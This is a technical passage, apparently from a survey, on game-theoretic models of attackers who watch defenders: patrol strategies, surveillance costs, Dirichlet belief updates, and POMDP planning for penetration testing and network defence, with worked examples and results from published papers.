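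| C-POMCP | none | 5 seconds | 13.2 |
| Grid over grouped states, with lookahead | 8.5 minutes | 0.95 seconds | 13.2 |

All of these methods could run despite the number of hidden states, but general-purpose search and training did much worse than methods that used knowledge of this particular network. Giving POMCP 600 times as much computing time lowered its cost by only a quarter. Adding a particle filter more than halved the cost of ordinary PPO but barely changed that of Cardiff, which was 13.3 with the filter.

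Le and Stadler got better results from PPO with a particle filter. Against an attacker who explores the whole network, their defender had an average cost of 11.6 over 100 periods, compared with 16.6 for Cardiff's. Against the more direct attacker in the table, the costs were much closer, at 12.8 and 13.8 respectively. Their network receives one randomly chosen particle instead of all of them, so it cannot distinguish a confident belief from an uncertain one.

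PPO's results also depend heavily on luck in training. Hammar and colleagues tested it on eight virtual servers running on three physical machines, where its average cost was 19.7, with a standard deviation of 9.3 across five evaluations. Their method, which combines a grid with simulations at each decision, had nearly the same average, 20.1, but a standard deviation of 0.45.

The methods differed most when the system changed. In a second version of the CAGE-2 test, the defender's decoys stop working after 20 periods. Cardiff's cost rose to 57.5, compared with 38.7 for C-POMCP with 30 seconds per decision and 37.9 for the grid method with longer simulations. Methods that plan at each decision can use a corrected simulator immediately, whereas trained policies need minutes or hours of further training. But the simulator has to be corrected first, because a planner that still simulated working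 decoys would keep relying on them.

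## What if the attacker does not know the defender's mixed strategy?

The attacker at the gate knew how often the guard came and went, and was unsure only about where the guard was. An attacker at Los Angeles airport may not know that checkpoints cover A and B together on 70% of days, and has to learn this by watching. The hidden state is then the mixed strategy itself, a list of probabilities, and the belief is a probability distribution over all such lists. There are infinitely many possible strategies here, while the attacker who was unsure whether the guard was diligent or lazy had only two to consider.

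### Counting deployments

An and colleagues make this problem manageable with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over lists of probabilities. Call each possible arrangement of the defender's resources a deployment, and let x_A be the probability that the defender chooses deployment A. Under a Dirichlet prior, the attacker's initial belief gives each mixed strategy x a density proportional to

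Π_A x_A^(α_A),

where each α_A is a number above −1 that describes the prior. If every α_A is 0, all mixed strategies are equally likely.

The attacker then watches for τ days and sees deployment A on o_A of them. If the defender draws each day's deployment independently, the probability of these observations under strategy x is proportional to Π_A x_A^(o_A). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, so the new belief is proportional to Π_A x_A^(α_A + o_A). This is another Dirichlet distribution, with the counts added to the old parameters. The average of x_A under this belief is the attacker's estimate of how likely deployment A is tomorrow. With N possible deployments, it equals

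Pr(A | o) = (α_A + o_A + 1) / (Σα + N + τ),

where Σα is the sum of the α_A over all deployments. The attacker therefore estimates probabilities as shares of sightings, after starting with α_A + 1 imaginary sightings of each deployment. The estimated coverage of a target is the sum of Pr(A | o) over the deployments that cover it.

Suppose an attacker with a uniform prior watches the airport for 20 days and sees checkpoints at A and B on 14 days, at A and C on 3, and at B and C on 3. The attacker adds one imaginary sighting of each pair and estimates their probabilities as 15/23, 4/23 and 4/23. The estimated coverage is therefore 19/23, or 83%, for A and for B, and 8/23, or 35%, for C. The true coverage is 85% for A and for B, and 30% for C.

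The attacker's belief over infinitely many strategies thus reduces to three counts. The counts are enough because the draws are independent, so their order carries no information, unlike the order of the lights at the gate. The reduction also requires the attacker to see the whole deployment each day. An attacker who drove past only road C and found a checkpoint there could not tell which of two deployments to count. An and colleagues leave that case for future work.

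*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the general form of this method, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. A player does not know the transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP and counts the transitions of each kind. Each state of the Bayes-adaptive MDP combines the visible state with these counts. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the Bayes-adaptive MDP has finitely many states if the number of periods is limited.

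### When a second look hurts the attacker

An and colleagues found a small game in which the attacker does worse with two observations than with one. One guard protects one of two targets, which are worth 1 and 0.99 to the attacker. Both players get 0 if the attacker hits the guarded target, and otherwise the defender loses what the attacker gains. The attacker has a uniform prior and makes a fixed number of observations, and the defender knows both facts. The defender's best payoff is −0.497 if the attacker observes once and −0.469 if the attacker observes twice.

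Let x be the probability that the guard protects target 1. After one look, the attacker thinks that the target they saw guarded has a coverage of 2/3, so they attack the other one. They see target 1 guarded with probability x and then attack target 2, which is unguarded with probability x. The defender's expected loss is therefore

0.99x² + (1 − x)²,

which is smallest at an x of about 0.50.

After two looks, the attacker may have seen each target guarded once. The attacker then estimates that each has a coverage of one half and attacks target 1, because it is worth 1 and target 2 is worth 0.99. The defender's loss becomes 0.99x³ + (1 − x)³ + 2x(1 − x)², where the last term comes from these ties. Ties happen nearly half the time, so the defender gains by guarding target 1 more often, with a probability of 0.61. The same calculation gives the following results for other numbers of looks.

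| Looks | Probability of guarding target 1 | Defender's best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.4975 |
| 2 | 0.61 | −0.4696 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.4975 |
| 4 | 0.56 | −0.4866 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | −0.4975 |

An odd number of looks cannot end in a tie, so the defender's advantage disappears at three looks and partly returns at four. Looking twice can hurt the attacker because the defender changes strategy in response, whereas free information never hurts a player who faces a fixed opponent.

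The effect can be much larger. In another of their games, one guard protects three targets worth 1.3, 1.3 and 1. If the attacker looks twice, the defender should guard the third target about 16% of the time, because an attacker who sees each of the first two guarded once will attack the third. If the attacker looks three times, no observations make the third target the most attractive, so the defender can ignore it and guard each of the other two half the time. The attacker's payoff falls from 0.78 to 0.65.

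The defender can use this only if they know exactly how many looks the attacker makes. In the two-target game, a defender who prepares for two looks gets −0.520 if the attacker makes only one, which is worse than the −0.497 they could get without knowing anything about the attacker's surveillance.

### Deciding when to stop watching

A real attacker can decide after each observation whether to continue. In 2013, An, Brown and colleagues, in *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*, modelled an attacker who loses λ for each look, for instance because watching risks capture. Let U(o) be the expected payoff from attacking the best target given the counts o. After τ looks, attacking is worth W(o) = U(o) − λτ, and the best attainable value is

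V(o) = max { W(o), Σ_A Pr(A | o) × V(o + one sighting of A) }.

This is the Bellman equation of a belief MDP whose states are the counts. Its probabilities come from the attacker's belief, so the attacker can solve it without knowing the defender's real strategy.

In the two-target game, suppose each look costs 0.022. The table gives the attacker's expected payoffs from each set of counts. It leaves out the cost of past looks because that does not affect the attacker's choice.

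| Times seen guarded (target 1, target 2) | Attack now | Look again |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.500 | 0.645 |
| 1, 0 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| 0, 1 | 0.667 | 0.670 |
| 1, 1 | 0.500 | 0.575 |
| 2, 0 | 0.743 | 0.721 |
| 0, 2 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| 2, 1 | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| 1, 2 | 0.600 | 0.597 |

The best policy is to watch until one target has been guarded twice and then attack the other, which takes at most three looks.

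An and colleagues prove that the attacker always stops after a bounded number of looks. Let S = Σα + N + τ be the total number of sightings so far, real and imaginary, and let C be the number in which a certain target was guarded. Its estimated coverage is C/S. Another look raises S by 1 and may also raise C by 1, so the estimate can fall by at most

C/S − C/(S + 1) = C/(S(S + 1)) ≤ 1/(S + 1).

Let M be the largest difference, over all targets, between the attacker's payoff from an unguarded target and from a guarded one. No single look can then raise the payoff from the best target by more than M/(S + 1). Once this is below λ, the look costs more than it can bring in. Every later look can bring in even less because S keeps growing, so a plan to take several more looks loses too. The attacker therefore attacks at once whenever

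τ > M/λ − Σα − N − 1.

The attacker looks at most 45 times if payoffs are between −10 and 10, there are five deployments, the prior is uniform and each look costs 0.4. In the two-target game the limit is 43, although the best policy never uses more than three looks.

### How many states the attacker has to solve

Because of this bound, the attacker's problem is an MDP with finitely many states, which backward induction can solve. It starts from the longest possible surveillance and works back to the first look. With N deployments and at most T looks, the number of possible sets of counts is

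(T + N)! / (T! × N!).

For 30 looks, this number is 324,632 with five deployments, about 3.4 × 10¹¹ with 15, and about 2.9 × 10¹⁶ with 28, which is the number of ways to place two guards at eight targets.

For a fixed number of deployments, the number of possible counts of how often each was seen grows only polynomially with the number of looks. With five deployments, doubling the limit from 30 looks to 60 multiplies the states by about 25. Both the 2013 paper and a later one on approximations describe the growth as exponential in the number of looks, which is true of sequences of observations. There are about 10²¹ of these with five deployments and up to 30 looks. The number of deployments is the more serious problem, since it also grows quickly with the number of guards and targets.

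The counts also resemble the regular grids of beliefs. After exactly 30 looks, each share of sightings is a multiple of 1/30, as on a grid with a resolution of 30. Here the grid causes no error, because the attacker cannot reach any belief between its points.

### Faster ways to find the attacker's policy

The theoretical limit on looks is usually far too high to use, so An and colleagues try shorter limits first. For each limit, they compute a lower bound on the value by assuming that an attacker who reaches the limit attacks at once, and an upper bound by assuming that this attacker gets the highest payoff in the game. If the bounds are equal before the first look, the answer is exact. Otherwise the program doubles the limit and recomputes them. A faster approximate version uses only the lower bound and stops when that bound no longer changes much.

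On random games with five targets and one guard, plain backward induction became impractical when the observation cost fell below 0.4. The exact method with two bounds was fast down to 0.3 but slowed sharply at 0.2. The approximate version took about the same time at every observation cost. When the observation cost was held at 0.6 and the number of deployments increased, plain backward induction failed at 15 deployments, the two-bound method failed at 20, and the approximate version still worked at 28.

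In *Approximation Approaches for Solving Security Games with Surveillance Cost*, Guo, An and Kolobov (2015) found that at a surveillance cost of 0.2, the theoretical limit averaged 65.3 looks, but the attacker's best policy never needed more than 1.24 on average. Because the attacker needs so few looks, their iterative deepening method first solves the problem with no looks allowed, then raises the limit until the value stops changing.

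| Method | Cost per look | Time | Same policy as the exact or near-exact method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, with two bounds | 0.2 | 69.6 seconds | |
| Iterative deepening | 0.2 | 0.0007 seconds | 100% of games |
| Backward induction, at most 24 looks | 0.06 | 58.9 seconds | |
| Iterative deepening | 0.06 | 2.5 seconds | 96% of games |

Iterative deepening can stop too early because the value of information does not always decline steadily. In the two-target game, with a cost of 0.022 per look, the attacker's value is 0.641 whether the limit is one look or two, because a second look can at best produce a tie, with no look left to break it. With a limit of three looks, the value rises to 0.645. A program that raised the limit one look at a time would stop at one. Guo and colleagues give a five-target game in which their method stops at a value of 6.40 when the best is about 6.44.

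They also adapted Monte Carlo tree search. The standard version did poorly because it spent much of its time trying the attack, which ends the simulation and has a payoff the program can already calculate. A version that always watched until the limit and then worked back along the path did much better, finding a nearly optimal defender strategy in 0.05 seconds, compared with 54 for the exact method. Methods that start from upper and lower bounds and tighten them through simulation were slower because the initial bounds were loose. With these methods, the defender's payoff did not always improve with more computing time, even though the attacker's computed policy steadily approached the best one.

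### The defender's optimisation

The attacker's policy depends on the prior, the payoffs and the cost, but not on the defender's actual strategy. The defender can therefore solve the attacker's problem once and keep a list of stopping points, which are the counts at which the attacker strikes, together with the target struck at each. The defender then chooses the mixed strategy x that maximises

Σ_o n(o) × Π_A x_A^(o_A) × (defender's expected payoff at the target attacked after o),

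where the sum covers the stopping points and n(o) is the number of orders of observation that lead to o without passing an earlier stopping point. The formula printed in the 2013 paper uses every order of the observations in o, which counts too many. In the two-target game, the attacker can reach "target 1 guarded twice, target 2 once" in two orders. The third order begins with two sightings of target 1, after which the attacker has already struck. With all three included, the probabilities of the stopping points would add up to more than 1.

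The objective is a polynomial in the x_A and is not concave, so a solver may find a strategy that is only locally best. The same difficulty arises in the 2012 paper, where the number of looks is fixed. In that paper, starting the solver from one, five or ten points gave very similar payoffs, while a convex approximation ran faster but produced much worse strategies.

In the two-target game, the defender's optimised strategy guards each target about half the time and earns −0.497, the same as against an attacker who knows the strategy. The attacker expects a net payoff of 0.645 but gets about 0.44 after the cost of an average of 2.5 looks is subtracted. The expectation is too high because a uniform prior treats a 90–10 split as no less likely than an even one. The attacker therefore expects looking to reveal a neglected target, but this defender guards both about equally.

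### How much the defender gains

An and colleagues compared three defenders on random games with five targets and one guard. One assumed the attacker knows the strategy exactly, one assumed the attacker takes a fixed number of looks, and one solved the attacker's problem of when to stop looking. Against an attacker who stops optimally, the third defender did best and the first did worst at every observation cost from 0.2 to 0.6. In the 2012 experiments, where the attacker took a fixed number of looks, a defender who planned for this also did much better than one who assumed full knowledge. This advantage held with payoffs from the system that schedules a canine unit among the eight terminals at Los Angeles airport.

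Part of this gain reflects a weakness in the full-knowledge strategy, which usually leaves the attacker indifferent between targets and assumes they break ties in the defender's favour. *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) gives an example in which this assumption fails. One guard protects one of two targets, each worth 1 to the attacker if unguarded and 0 otherwise. An attack on target 1 gives the defender 1 if it is guarded and 0 if not, while an attack on target 2 gives the defender 0 if it is guarded and −1 if not. If the guard divides the time equally and the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour, they attack target 1 and the defender gets 0.5 on average. An attacker who estimates the strategy from an odd number of observations never sees a tie. They choose each target half the time, so the defender gets 0 on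 average, however large that number is.

The defender can fix this by guarding target 2 a little more than half the time, so that target 1 looks more attractive. The margin has to be large enough that the randomness of the attacker's sample is unlikely to hide it. Against an attacker with 101 observations, guarding target 2 with probability 0.6 gives the defender about 0.38.

This fragility is common. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that if the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the best commitment almost always either involves no randomising or leaves the attacker another best response that is worse for the defender. In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) show for a leader with two actions that the loss from such a commitment does not vanish as the number of observations grows, as long as that number stays finite. They propose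 moving the strategy slightly away from the tie, by an amount that shrinks as the follower gets more observations. In random security games with five targets, this did far better on average than the original commitment. The method uses the number of observations but not the attacker's prior, so some of the gains An and colleagues report are probably available without modelling that prior.

In zero-sum games, where each player's gain is the other's loss, the defender has much less reason to model surveillance. An attacker who misjudges the defender's strategy can do no better than a fully informed one, so a strategy designed for a fully informed attacker never does worse than expected. Blum and colleagues prove that the defender's gain from tailoring the strategy to an attacker with k observations is at most roughly proportional to √(ln(mdk)/k), for m guards who can each cover up to d targets.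 This bound does not depend on the total number of targets. In the two-target game, the gain from tailoring the strategy to two observations is only 0.028. However, the bound is weak for short surveillance. With one guard who covers one target and an attacker who makes 20 observations, the bound in the proof is 0.88 on a scale from −1 to 1. Blum and colleagues point out that several deployed systems use zero-sum payoffs. An and colleagues' experiments use random games that are not zero-sum, so the two sets of results are compatible.

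### What the defender has to know

The defender must know the attacker's payoffs and prior, and either the number of looks or the cost of each, to compute the best strategy. The two papers by An and colleagues test what happens when the defender is wrong about the number or cost of looks. In the 2012 experiments, payoffs ranged from −100 to 100. Each row below shows how much the defender lost by assuming the wrong number of looks.

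| Actual looks | Assumed 5 | Assumed 10 | Assumed full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 8.2 | 35.9 |
| 10 | 21.7 | 0 | 26.2 |

Overestimating the number of looks hurt the defender less than underestimating it, and both hurt less than assuming the attacker had full knowledge. The 2013 paper tested defenders who overestimated the cost of a look by up to 0.2, and so expected too little surveillance. They did better than defenders who used the other two models with no error. The paper did not test underestimates of the cost, because low costs made the problem too slow to solve.

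The 2012 paper also suggests estimating the number of looks by computing the attacker's payoff for different numbers of looks and searching for the peak. The search assumes that the payoff rises to a single peak and then falls. But in the two-target game with free looks, the payoff rises, falls, rises and falls again as the number of looks increases from zero to four.

Neither paper tests a defender who is wrong about the attacker's prior, although most of the gain may depend on knowing it. The 2012 tests usually set every α_A to 10, which is equivalent to 55 imaginary sightings spread evenly over five deployments. An attacker who then saw the same deployment ten times in a row would raise that deployment's estimated probability only from 20% to 32%. In the 2013 model, with an observation cost of 0.2, the attacker hardly watches. Against such attackers, the defender gains mainly from knowing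 their prior.

The two-target game shows how risky this can be. An attacker with a uniform prior who never looks always attacks target 1, so the defender can guard target 1 all the time and lose nothing. If the attacker instead initially thought that target 1 was guarded 51% of the time, they would attack target 2, and that defender would lose 0.99. A defender who guarded each target about half the time would lose 0.497 either way.

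The defender can prepare for a range of attacker beliefs. Kouam and Rass model a network defender who does not know the attacker's belief but knows the Dirichlet distribution it comes from. Their program samples beliefs from this distribution, computes the attacker's best route under each, and chooses which machines to protect so as to minimise the attacker's average chance of success. For a given choice of machines, their bound shows that 738 sampled beliefs are enough to estimate this chance to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. They justify the known distribution by assuming that the defender creates it through planted configuration traces and deliberate leaks. A defender who has planted nothing, or whose attacker distrusts the leaks, still has to guess the distribution.

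## What if the defender moves or changes the system while the attacker watches?

An attacker who counts checkpoints for twenty days learns something that stays fixed. A patroller's position or a server's software can change between looks, so old observations become less useful, as they do at the gate. The difficulty of the attacker's problem then depends mainly on what the attacker can see while the hidden state changes.

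### An attacker who sees every move

*Patrol Security Game* (2024) considers three levels of visibility for an attacker who knows the patrol strategy. With full visibility, the attacker always knows where the patroller is. With local visibility, the attacker picks a site and sees the patroller only at that site. With no visibility, the attacker never sees the patroller.

Full visibility removes the need for a belief. Vorobeychik, An and colleagues (2014), in *Computing Solutions in Infinite-Horizon Discounted Adversarial Patrolling Games*, have in mind coast guard boats, which anyone on the shore can watch. The defender commits to a patrol π, which gives the probability of each next position z after a short history s of recent positions. The attacker then solves

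V(s) = max { best payoff from striking now, γ × Σ_z π(z | s) × V(s followed by z) }.

The payoff from striking a target depends on how likely the patroller is to reach it before the attack ends. The attacker solves the Bellman equation of an ordinary MDP with one state for each short history. The defender's larger problem of choosing π can also be manageable. When an attack lasts one period and the players have opposite interests, Vorobeychik and colleagues computed patrols for 1,000 targets in under 200 seconds. Longer attacks make the problem harder to solve. With ten targets and attacks of three periods, a patrol that depended only on the current position took 0.3 seconds to compute and limited the attacker's payoff to 0.52. A patrol that depended on the last three positions took 22 minutes and limited the payoff to 0.47.

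Recent work often gives the attacker even more information. In *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games*, the attacker learns which road the patroller has taken as soon as the patroller sets off.

### An attacker who sees only one place

In the 1970s, New York put a uniformed policeman on every ten-car subway train. At first he walked from one end to the other and back, so a mugger who struck in an end car as soon as he left had 17 periods before he returned. This patrol prompted Alpern and Katsikas (2018), in *The Uniformed Patroller Game*, to study attackers who see a patroller only at close range. Their attacker waits at one site until the patroller has come and gone, and strikes once the patroller has been away for d periods in a row. If the patroller returns sooner, the count restarts.

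Suppose one patroller guards three sites, each connected by a path only to a central post. An attack takes two periods, and the patroller stops it by being at the site in either period. From the post, the patroller goes to each site with probability p and stays with probability 1 − 3p. From a site, the patroller always returns to the post, which Alpern and Katsikas show is best.

Let q be the attacker's belief that the patroller is at the centre, given that the patroller is not at the attacker's site. In the first period after the patroller leaves, q is 1. If the patroller stays away for another period, Bayes' rule gives

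q′ = (1 − 3pq) / (1 − pq).

The denominator is the probability that the patroller does not return to the attacker's site. The numerator is the probability that the patroller is then at the centre, having either stayed there or returned from another site. An attack that starts at belief q fails with probability pq, because only a patroller at the centre can arrive in time. The results for p = 0.184 are as follows.

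| Periods since the patroller left | Belief that the patroller is at the centre | Chance that an attack started now fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.184 |
| 2 | 0.551 | 0.101 |
| 3 | 0.775 | 0.142 |
| 4 | 0.668 | 0.123 |
| 5 | 0.720 | 0.132 |
| many | 0.703 | 0.129 |

The attacker should strike in the second period, whatever the value of p. After that, the belief rises again because a patroller who had gone to another site is on the way back. The belief is always lowest in the second period because q′ falls as q rises, and q = 1 occurs only in the first period. The attacker can therefore play optimally without knowing p. The patroller does best with p of about 0.184, which stops 10.1% of attacks.

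The number of periods since the last sighting can replace the belief because a sighting tells the attacker exactly where the patroller is, and afterwards the attacker observes only absence. Ten periods of absence lead to ten beliefs, one after another, while ten looks at the light can lead to 1,024 different ones. On any network, the attacker can compute the next belief after an absence by applying the patrol's movement probabilities, setting the probability of the attacker's own site to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to one. An attacker who arrives while the patroller is away doesn't know the count. Alpern and Katsikas show that this attacker can do no better than one who knows the count, since an attacker who knew it could ignore it.

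The counter also works if the attacker sometimes fails to notice a visit, provided the attacker knows how often this happens. Each belief then includes some chance that the patroller is at the site unseen, but a sighting still resets the belief. False sightings would break the method, because a sighting would no longer prove that the patroller was at the site.

The best wait depends on the network. On a line of five sites, it is ten periods for an attack that takes two periods and targets an end site. The attack then fails 6.5% of the time, barely less than the 6.6% after a very long wait. An attacker who strikes as soon as the patroller leaves fails 43% of the time.

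### What the patroller loses by being visible

In the three-site example, an attacker who never sees the patroller can choose a site at random. The patroller can visit only one site during the two periods of an attack, so at most a third of attacks fail. The patroller can reach one third by never pausing and choosing a random site on every trip from the centre. This patroller spends one period in six at each site, so an attack fails with probability 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3.

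The same patrol does not work against an attacker who can see the site. If the patroller never pauses at the centre, after two periods of absence they must be at another site, and the attack always succeeds. Pausing at the centre makes the patroller's position harder to infer but wastes time.

| What the attacker sees | Share of attacks that the best patrol stops |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% |
| The patroller, when at the attacker's site | 10% |
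| The patroller, everywhere | 0% |

The last row is 0 because the attacker can wait until the patroller is at another site. In these figures, the patroller can choose a new patrol for each level of sight, but may not use memory in the middle row. If the patroller at the centre remembers whether they have just arrived, the share of attacks stopped rises from 10.1% to 13.6%.

Seeing slightly more does not always help the attacker much. Alpern and Katsikas also study four sites in a ring around a centre and let the attacker see which way the patroller leaves. The best patrol then stops 16.67% of attacks, down from 16.95%. If the patroller did not adjust, the attacker could wait for them to leave by the centre before attacking, and the patrol would stop only about 13%.

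A defender sometimes loses nothing by being visible. Lin (2020), in *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter*, studies a base that sends patrollers around a perimeter at a limited average rate. Suppose the base can send an average of 0.8 patrollers in the time an attack takes. If patrollers pass at fixed intervals, an attacker who strikes just after one passes will finish before the next arrives. The base can avoid this by dividing time into periods as long as one attack and sending a patroller at the start of each with probability 0.8. Every attack then overlaps exactly one of these starting points, and the attacker cannot predict from earlier patrols whether a patroller will come. Each attack therefore meets a patroller with probability 0.8, whether or not the attacker has been watching. Lin proves that the base could not do better with undercover patrollers.

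Lin's base can send a patroller past any point at any time, so a recent visit need not make another one less likely. But a single patroller on a network has to travel, so an attacker who sees them leave a site learns something about when they can return. Alpern and Katsikas ask why patrols wear uniforms if this helps the attacker. They suggest that a visible patrol may persuade some attackers to give up, which their model does not allow.

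### When the attacker does not know the patrol

Most of these calculations assume that the attacker knows the patrol's probabilities. *Delayed and Time-Variant Patrolling Strategies against Attackers with Local Observation Capabilities* (Diaz Alvarenga, Basilico and Carpin, 2019) considers an attacker who knows neither these probabilities nor the layout of the sites. This attacker records the patroller's visits to one site, forecasts the next return, and strikes if the forecast leaves enough time. The attacker also misses some visits, which can merge two short gaps into one long one and make the site look safer to attack than it is. The patroller makes forecasting harder by adding random delays and by occasionally changing the movement probabilities without changing each site's long-run share of visits. In preliminary tests, these changes improved protection at most sites.

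People may not learn a patrol well even when they can see all of it. In an experiment in *Adversarial Uncertainty in Multi-Robot Patrol* (Agmon, Kraus and colleagues, 2009), 71 computer science students watched simulated robots circle a perimeter for 60 seconds and then chose where to break in. In each period the robots either all continued or all turned round, with fixed probabilities that the students did not know. In one setting, neighbouring robots were eight segments apart and a break-in took six periods.

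Agmon and colleagues compared several patrols. One maximises the chance of detection at the weakest segment, which is optimal against an attacker who knows everything. Another is designed for an attacker who picks at random among the three weakest segments.

| | Patrol for a fully informed attacker | Patrol for an attacker unsure among three segments |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the robots continue in the same direction | 0.70 | 0.93 |
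| Detection at the weakest segment | 24% | 11% |
| Students who chose the target segments | 29% chose the weakest | about 50% chose one of the three weakest |
| Average detection at the target segments | 24% | 34% |
| Average detection elsewhere | 49% | 83% |

Overall, the second patrol would have detected roughly 58% of the students and the first about 42%, a statistically significant difference. In a larger setting, with 16 segments between robots, the patrol that allowed for the most uncertainty again did best, but the difference was not significant.

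The result depends on how long the attacker watches. In trials where they watched for only 5 or 30 seconds, the students chose arbitrarily. A burglar with a month to watch would come closer to finding the weakest segment, where the patrol that did best in the experiment detects less than half as many intruders as the other patrol.

### Computer networks with hidden configurations

A penetration tester attacks a computer network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. In *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2012) plan such tests with a POMDP. The tester knows how the machines connect and what the firewalls block. The hidden state is the software on each machine, which users may have updated since the last test.

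In the paper's small example, the tester attacks one machine that may run two programs. Each program is absent, present but safe, or vulnerable. The machine may also have a protection mechanism that defeats attacks on both programs. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 configurations, and two more states, "under the tester's control" and "test abandoned", bring the total to 20. The tester can scan for either program, attack either program or give up. Every scan or attack reduces the tester's reward by 10, and gaining control adds 100.

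Sarraute and colleagues derive the starting belief from the last test. They assume that the tester knew the configuration exactly at that time, and use estimated daily update probabilities to project it forward. After 30 days, the protection mechanism is on with probability above 70%. Suppose a scan shows that the first program is present. An attack on the second program would then succeed about 20% of the time and is worth 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10. If an attack on the first program has already failed, the protection mechanism is probably on. The second attack's chance of success then falls to about 5%, so it is worth −5 and the tester should give up. Earlier planners could not use the evidence from a failed attack, because they scanned everything first and then assumed the most likely configuration.

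Each additional machine multiplies the number of states. Ten machines with 18 configurations each have about 3.6 trillion combinations, and real machines run far more than two programs. Sarraute and colleagues therefore split the problem into four levels.

1. Divide the network into parts such that the tester can reach each part only through one subnetwork of the part before it. Start with the farthest parts and work back, adding the value of each part to the reward for taking the subnetwork that leads to it.
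2. Within a part, compare the possible paths to each valuable subnetwork and keep the best.
3. Within a subnetwork, choose which machine to attack first. Once the tester controls it, the firewall no longer protects the others.
4. Solve a POMDP for each single machine, using SARSOP.

The second and third levels can miss good plans, but they never overestimate a plan's value. On networks small enough to solve as a single POMDP, with up to six machines, splitting the problem lost 1.96% of the value on average and 14.1% in the worst case. With about 100 machines and 100 possible attacks, the method took less than 37 seconds. The loss on networks that large is unknown because nobody could compute the best plan for comparison, but the average loss had already risen to 4.4% at six machines.

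The split works partly because the model treats updates on different machines as independent, so a failure on one machine gives no information about the others. If an administrator installs the same update everywhere, that failure is useful evidence about the other machines, and a planner that treats each machine separately will not use it.

### An unseen defender as decaying information

In the model of Sarraute and colleagues, software changes between tests but not during one. A real administrator may close a port or patch a machine halfway through an attack. *POMDP + Information-Decay* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and El-Mahassni, 2020) represents this unseen defender by a single number d, the decay factor. In each period, any network feature that the attacker's current action does not affect keeps its value with probability 1 − d and otherwise switches to one of its other possible values, all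 equally likely.

Suppose the attacker has just confirmed a yes-or-no fact, such as that a port is open. After k periods without another look, the probability that it is still true is

1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2d)^k.

With d = 0.1, this is 90% after one period, 66% after five and 55% after ten. The formula comes from repeating the prediction step of the belief update. The guard's movement at the gate has the same effect, pulling the attacker's belief 60% of the way towards 2/3 each period.

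The model does not represent the defender's goals. A machine can switch from "not yet compromised" to "compromised" as easily as the reverse, so a change by the defender can even compromise one for the attacker. Schwartz and colleagues note that other probabilities would be simple to use if the attacker knew more about the defender.

The attacker may not know d either. Schwartz and colleagues add it to the hidden state, as an attacker might do with a guard's diligence. They allow only ten values of d, which multiplies the number of states by ten. The attacker learns d from how often it finds that the network has changed.

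They tested both versions in simulation. In the first scenario, with 3,072 states when d is known, the attacker tries to take control of one machine. In the second, with 128 states, the attacker needs at least five steps to steal data from a two-machine network. They ran each attacker 1,000 times against each defender. The comparison included an ordinary POMDP attacker, who assumes that nothing changes. The second scenario also included an "oracle", who planned against one particular skilled defender and could see every defender's next move.

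| Defender | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The decay attackers did about as well as the ordinary one, except that learning d cost a little in the second scenario |
| Random changes | Both decay attackers did much better than the ordinary one, and also beat the oracle |
| Skilled defender (second scenario only) | The oracle did best, but both decay attackers always reached the goal and earned much more than the ordinary attacker |

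The oracle did badly against random changes because it had planned for a different defender. Any decay factor from 0.05 to 0.45 gave similar results, even though at 0.45 the attacker considers a yes-or-no fact only 55% reliable one period after checking it. The attacker seems to benefit more from expecting changes than from knowing their rate. Above about 0.5, however, the attacker wasted time repeating actions.

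The results for a known d use the best value of d for each defender, which a real attacker could not pick in advance. The version that learns d lacked this advantage but performed about as well against active defenders. Both scenarios are tiny, and how the method would perform against a defender who tries to exploit it remains open.

### How much is a hidden defence worth?

In a March 2026 paper, Kouam and Rass compare three kinds of attacker against a network defender who protects a fixed set of machines. The informed attacker knows which machines the defender has protected. The partly informed attacker holds a belief drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The blind attacker considers every choice of machines equally likely.

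The attacker is already inside the network and moves towards a target along an attack graph, a map of which break-ins lead to which others. The defender doesn't know where the attacker is and treats every starting point as equally likely. The defender is away for random periods, during which the attacker makes two moves per unit of time on average. The probability that the attacker completes at least n moves before the defender returns is (2/3)^n, which is 44% for two moves and 13% for five. A protected machine always catches an attacker who enters it.

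Kouam and Rass give a small example with six nodes. Two short routes to the target, one through B and one through C, each succeed with probability 0.80 if unprotected. A longer route through D and E succeeds with probability 0.35. The defender can protect one node. An informed attacker takes an unprotected short route and succeeds with probability 0.80 whatever the defender does. For an attacker who thinks each of the four nodes is equally likely to be protected, Kouam and Rass give 0.60. This is the success probability the attacker expects, and a defender who protects B or C can make the actual probability lower.

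| What the attacker knows | Defender's choice | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Which node the defender has protected | any node | 0.80 |
| That the defender tosses a coin between B and C | B or C at random | 0.40 |
| Nothing, and picks a short route at random | B or C | 0.40 |
| Nothing, and the defender can predict the route | the node on that route | 0 |

Kouam and Rass's model rules out randomised defences, so it does not cover the second row. In that row, the coin toss alone halves the attacker's success, even if the attacker knows about it. Keeping the strategy secret as well helps only if the defender can predict what an attacker who doesn't know it will do. Kouam and Rass assume that the defender can do this in the blind case, where they compute the attacker's route first and then choose the best defence against it.

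The tests also covered three realistic attack graphs. The graph for the MiR100, a mobile industrial robot, has 16 nodes and few alternative routes. The same defence was best against all three attackers, and each attacker had the same success, so hiding the defence did not help the defender. The graph for Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable demonstration network, has 33 nodes and gives the attacker four largely separate ways in. The best defence depended on what the attacker knew, and the defence designed for an informed attacker was not the best one against a partly informed attacker. The third graph, of a robot arm, has only nine nodes, and the best defence again concentrated on nodes near the targets.

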